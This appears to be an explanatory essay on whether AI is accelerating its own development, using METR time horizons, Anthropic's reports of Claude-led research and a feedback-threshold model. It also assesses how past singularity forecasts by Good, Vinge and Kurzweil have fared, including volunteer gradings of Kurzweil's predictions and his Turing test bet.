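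METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though later estimates by other organisations are closer to four months. If the doubling time stays at four months, the horizon will grow exponentially, and faster than it used to. The growth rate would keep rising only if the doubling time kept shrinking.

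The horizon may no longer show such a change. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The estimates are therefore least certain for the systems that do the most AI research.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic counted work as led by Claude if Claude did it under human supervision, and used its own models to classify the work. Over the same period, the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

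The two findings are compatible. Suppose a project needs all its parts in fixed proportions and AI finishes 26 percent of the work instantly. The other 74 percent takes as long as before, so the project goes only 35 percent faster. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly, or people would have to find ways around the slow parts.

Other measures vary widely, partly because they count different things. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code can increase without a matching gain in results. Anthropic staff surveyed for the report on Claude Mythos Preview estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates call for caution,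 since a 2025 METR study of experienced programmers found that AI reduced their productivity.

AI systems are also better at some research tasks than others. According to company reports that Cunningham and colleagues cite, they generally beat people at improving a piece of software when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging. They may be getting better at choosing what to do. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

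### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures to test whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI alone keeps raising the rate of progress, without more people or computing power. This requires each software improvement to increase research effort enough to produce another improvement at least as large.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so the returns to research are about 1. Research effort must therefore rise by the same percentage as efficiency.
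2. A tenfold gain in efficiency raises a system's score on the Epoch index by about 15 points, so a gain of roughly 15 percent raises it by one point.
3. The feedback sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer system raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

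Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the recent past. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. If AI now makes research four times as productive, research productivity has risen by an average of about 9 percent per point. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

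| Total gain in research productivity over 16 points | Average gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% |
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 9% |
| 12 times | 15% (the threshold) |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes the productivity of people, who are only one of the inputs to research. The true gain per point could therefore be well below 9 percent.

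The threshold is uncertain, however, because the estimates of software progress that they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small systems to tenfold. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would rise to about 18 percent at 2.5-fold, the figure for the largest systems, and fall to about 7 percent at tenfold, low enough for a 9 percent gain to exceed it. A rough check suggests that the tenfold figure is too high. If software improves threefold a year and the computing used for training grows four- or fivefold, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than it has. With tenfold software progress, it should rise by at least 24 points a year.

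The gain per point may also have increased recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the recent gain would be about 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect probably is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

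Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the effect from spending. Older data suggest that a one-point gain on the index helps about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI system. In their model, the overall benefit to research is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. That share would have to be at least half for the benefit to reach the 15 percent threshold. Companies do not publish the share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. But it may be rising fast, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

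### A faster pace or a rising one?

AI could make research permanently faster without making it keep accelerating. Suppose AI systems take over programming and double the speed of research, but later systems speed it up no further. After that one increase, the pace of progress would depend on people, computing and the supply of ideas, as it did before. For research to keep accelerating, each new system would have to speed it up again.

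A temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, could at first look like a lasting one. Suppose training a system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total computing by 45 percent. Even if it needed no computing at all, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up while AI researchers worked on the easier process, then stall until they learned to improve the other. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

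AI systems that do research are likely to be most useful where they can check results quickly and cheaply, as in programming, mathematics and the tuning of existing software. Progress in those fields could accelerate while AI improved more slowly at work that is harder to judge. The acceleration could still spread to that work if, for example, AI systems found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

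In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets the record as showing that AI progress moved to a faster pace but did not keep accelerating. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month that progress has sped up because AI is building AI. Naam's reading fits the published capability measures better, since the Epoch index has risen at a nearly constant pace for two years, even though spending on computing and staff grew very quickly over that period. But Amodei can see his company's internal results, and most of the growth in AI-led research at Anthropic came in 2026, too recently to have had much effect on a two-year trend.

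A steady pace of progress does not prove that the feedback from AI to its own development is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a simple model that this feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification, for instance because researchers are more productive to begin with. If companies learn from one another's improvements, the industry can be self-amplifying even though no single company is, so measurements at one company could miss the effect.

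AI companies could help distinguish these possibilities by publishing how fast their software efficiency has grown since 2024, along with their spending on staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. If efficiency growth sped up while spending growth did not, that would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency growth sped up only when spending growth did, the extra money would be the more likely cause.

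Experiments could test the cause more directly. A company could randomly assign successive versions of its AI to different research teams and measure how much sooner the teams with the newer version reach the same result. If the speed-up were a one-time gain, this benefit would shrink from one version to the next, whereas continuing acceleration requires it to stay above the threshold. Ho and Whitfill also propose randomly giving researchers different computing budgets to measure how much a shortage of chips slows them. Because such experiments are expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

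## How have the forecasts fared?

Of the long-range forecasts by Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, only Good's has clearly failed. The main dates that Vinge and Kurzweil gave have not yet come. Kurzweil's few hundred predictions for 2009 and 2019, which volunteers have since graded, offer a better test of his method.

| Forecast | What would count as success | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, within the twentieth century | A machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual work | Missed |
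| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | A mind beyond the human level that drives further progress | Open for four more years |
| Kurzweil, 1999: human-level AI by 2029 | A computer passes a strict Turing test | Open for three more years |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity in 2045 | One year's new computers have a billion times the power of all human brains | Not due for 19 years |

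### The long-range dates

Good's machine is now 26 years late. But he called it "more probable than not", and a forecaster who says that should expect to be wrong fairly often, so one miss is weak evidence against his judgement. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, highlights the first sentence of Good's paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He thinks Good feared that people would otherwise destroy themselves, which they have not done so far.

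Vinge's forecast is harder to grade, because he also counted people working closely with computers as a possible form of superhuman intelligence. *AI #196*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. If the proof stands, a generous judge might call the pair superhuman at mathematics. But the same issue describes AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing. Vinge also considered an "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, and the published measures of AI ability do not show one so far.

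One version of Vinge's forecast allowed thirty years from 1993, and that deadline has passed. But he also thought computing might stop getting cheaper in the early 2000s if no singularity was coming, and it kept getting cheaper.

Kurzweil has kept 2045 as his date for the singularity, which also appears in Playboy's *Ray Kurzweil* (2016). But he has changed what he expects to happen then, so anyone judging the forecast will have to choose which version to assess.

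### How Kurzweil graded himself

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, divided the description of 2009 into 147 predictions and graded them as follows:

- 115 entirely correct (78 percent)
- 12 "essentially correct" (8 percent)
- 17 partially correct (12 percent)
- 3 wrong (2 percent)

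Kurzweil's figure of 86 percent accuracy is the sum of the first two groups. The claim is sometimes overstated. He told Fortune (2017) that 86 percent of his predictions were correct and 78 percent were right to the year, but AI for Good, a United Nations website, quotes him as saying that 86 percent were "correct to the year".

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two of its deadline. He argues that his predictions were for decades, not single years, and that his critics had expected the events to come decades or centuries later, or never. This is a fair reply to someone who thought a technology impossible, but a weaker one when the forecast is mainly about the date. Kurzweil himself says he began studying trends because inventors fail mostly because of bad timing.

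The late predictions account for only 8 of the 86 points, however. Much more of the score depends on how he interprets his own wording. He predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and marked this correct by counting music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. He also predicted that computers would commonly be part of clothing and jewellery. His evidence included music players that people clipped to their shirts and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He rated his prediction of "at least a dozen computers" on and around the body "essentially correct" by counting each of the several processors inside a device.

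Kurzweil nearly always interprets a vague forecast in the way that makes it true. Some of these readings are defensible. A smartphone, for example, is a computer in every sense that mattered to the forecast.

The number of predictions also depends on who counts them. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same book and graded 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94 percent in all. Another grader later found 172. How predictions are counted can change the score. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts this as two predictions would mark the one about intelligent roads wrong and the one about local roads right, although the second required no foresight.

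### How volunteers graded him

*Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) describes an independent assessment of Kurzweil's predictions organised by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford. Armstrong first graded ten random predictions himself and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited nine volunteers to rate the 172 statements about 2009 as "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". Malo Bourgon organised a second group through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for their work.

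Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019. According to *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, each volunteer received 105 statements in random order. Of the 34 who returned ratings, 24 graded every statement. The results were much worse than those for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the raters called 52 percent of the predictions plainly false and only 12 percent plainly true.

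| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 147 | 86% | – | 2% (another 12% partly correct) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The two groups that graded the 2009 predictions differ by 12 points on the same statements, so the volunteers' scores are only approximate. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested several reasons for the much larger gap between the volunteers' scores and Kurzweil's own. Raters may not have known how far some technologies had spread, or may have read vague statements less charitably than Kurzweil did. Kurzweil may also have believed that new products were more common than they were. He treats a technology as common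 once a few companies sell it, whereas most people would expect to see it around them.

The raters agreed moderately well on the 2019 predictions. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged about 1, out of a possible 2 on the five-point scale. They were unanimous about only five statements, all of which they considered false.

None of these percentages shows how much skill the forecasts required. A score of 42 percent would be poor for predictions that the sun will rise and remarkable for predictions of next year's inventions. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30 percent was much better than chance, but nobody has a good way to calculate what chance would be here. It would be better to compare the forecasts with what other people expected at the time, and one reader of Armstrong's post proposed collecting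 such judgements for Kurzweil's next set of predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the 1999 book as one of five case studies in analysing AI forecasts.

### What he got right and wrong

Kurzweil's most accurate predictions were about how people would use ordinary computers. In the 1990s, when most computers sat on desks, he predicted that people would mainly use portable ones by 2009. Laptops first outsold desktops worldwide in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. He was also right that small devices would store their data on chips without moving parts. Among his predictions for 2019, the raters gave one of the best scores to his prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

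Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power were right about the direction but often too early. He had expected a top supercomputer in 2009 to run at 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations per second. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", and Kurzweil replied that it was a few years off, because IBM planned to start a machine of that speed in 2012. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the forecast was more than ten times the actual speed of the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2009, about 1.8 petaflops, but a speed that doubles every year grows tenfold in three or four years.

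The price of computing fell further behind Kurzweil's forecasts. His 2005 figures implied that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. That year, Nvidia sold the RTX 3080, a graphics card that performs about 3 × 10¹³ standard operations per second, for $699. At that price, $1,000 bought roughly 1/230 of the computing power he had expected, or about 1/60 counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use. A gap of that size takes eight to ten years to close if computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, the pace he reported in 2024.

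Kurzweil did badly at predicting what would replace existing hardware. He expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be common in computer circuits by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon. One reader of Armstrong's first assessment thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps arrived only a few years before 2019. Neural networks also came into wide use, which few people in 1999 expected.

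All five statements that the raters unanimously rejected were about virtual reality. Kurzweil had written that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images realistic enough to make people think the caller was in the room. He also wrote that artificial touch would be widely available and fully convincing, and that people would often prefer it to physical contact. Headsets and touch devices exist, but most people do not use them for ordinary calls.

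Kurzweil predicted in his 2001 essay that within ten years, new treatments would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. World life expectancy rose by only a few months a year over that decade. When Fortune asked him for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

Kurzweil may mostly be early, and his score may improve. Many of his statements will stay true once they become true, so later raters should find more of them correct. But a late success may have little to do with his theory. He predicted that most meetings and teaching would take place remotely by 2019. Both did for a while in 2020, because of the pandemic rather than a sudden improvement in the technology.

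### The wager on the Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go, with interest, to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each exchange text messages with one computer and three people, spending two hours with each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to meet two conditions:

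- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The judges and the human candidates may not use computers to enhance their intelligence. Either side may lie about their lives. Kurzweil can call for an early test if he raises the money, and the final test will be in 2029.

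AI systems have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, reached 56 percent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, reached 23 percent, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the study included as a baseline.

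Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Alan Turing's original instructions more closely and allowed longer conversations. Only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that models passed earlier tests because the time limits were short. That seems plausible, but GPT-4 is also older and weaker than GPT-4.5, so the two experiments do not show whether the extra time or the weaker model made the difference.

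Kapor's bet with Kurzweil has three years left, and forecasters expect Kapor to lose. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question about the bet on the forecasting website Metaculus. By October 2025, its 525 participants put the chance of a pass at 85 percent. Kurzweil has said that if a computer passes in 2033 instead, he will have lost the bet but been right about the future.

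Passing the Turing test would not settle whether AI had reached the human level at everything. A system could imitate a person in conversation and still be unable to run a laboratory, while one far better than people at mathematics might fail the test because its answers were too good.

### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts appear to disagree by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events. Automated coding means AI can do all the programming at an AI company. Human-level AI matches people across most kinds of work, and superintelligence is much better than the best people at nearly everything. Any of these could arrive without a singularity, which also requires very fast change or a future that people can't predict.

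| Forecaster | Event | Median | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Start of an intelligence explosion | 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | 2034 | Around January 2026 |
| Metaculus | AI passes a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges | May 2029 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
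| AI Impacts survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Late 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Spring 2026 |

Metaculus requires a single "general" system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. The robotics requirement could delay the date when a system qualifies, even if AI does most office work much earlier.

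Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. The combined answer from 2,778 researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the even-odds date was 2116. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks.

Most of these medians have moved earlier. The median date for all tasks in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was 2060, and in 2020 forecasters on Metaculus thought general AI was several decades away. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, have moved in both directions. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI automating its own development during 2027, although *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and that some of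 his colleagues expected it later.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put fully automated coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. The group moved its dates slightly earlier in an August 2026 update. By November, jefftk reports, it expected an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027. That is the same start date as in its original forecast, about a year and a half earlier.

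Such large revisions suggest that the medians are sensitive to the latest results. They are useful summaries of opinion, but they will probably change again. An older pattern is also a reason for caution. In a paper hosted by Open Philanthropy, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts and non-experts alike have most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they made the forecast.

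Forecasters have recently erred in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 percent and AI specialists at 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Forecasters who were that far off about mathematics may also be predicting human-level AI too late.

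Forecasts of when AI will do practical work have tended to be too early. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an article on Ramez Naam's website, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's test results implied. The article argues that tests favour tidy tasks with clear answers, whereas real projects are messier. If so, a forecaster could underestimate AI's next test score and still expect AI to do a researcher's job too early.

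### What a good record on hardware can support

Kurzweil's record gives some reason to expect computing to keep getting cheaper at a roughly exponential pace. People who predicted in the 1990s that progress was about to stop did worse. But many of his successes, such as lighter laptops, more portable devices and electronic memory, depend on the same trend in chips, so they are closer to one correct forecast than to dozens of separate ones.

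Kurzweil's record gives much less support to his date of 2045. To meet it, computing would have to improve faster than it ever has for a sustained period, and his past forecasts of computing power were already too high. The date is also 40 years after the book that made it famous, and his ten-year forecasts were more accurate than his twenty-year ones, though that comparison is rough because different people graded the two sets.

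The record also shows that cheap computing alone can change little. Computers became vastly more powerful between 1999 and 2019, yet most of what Kurzweil expected them to do for medicine, the senses and daily life did not happen on time. A singularity requires computing to transform almost everything, and his predictions of that kind have been his least accurate. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is better supported, because more computing did eventually bring the language and pattern-recognition abilities he described.
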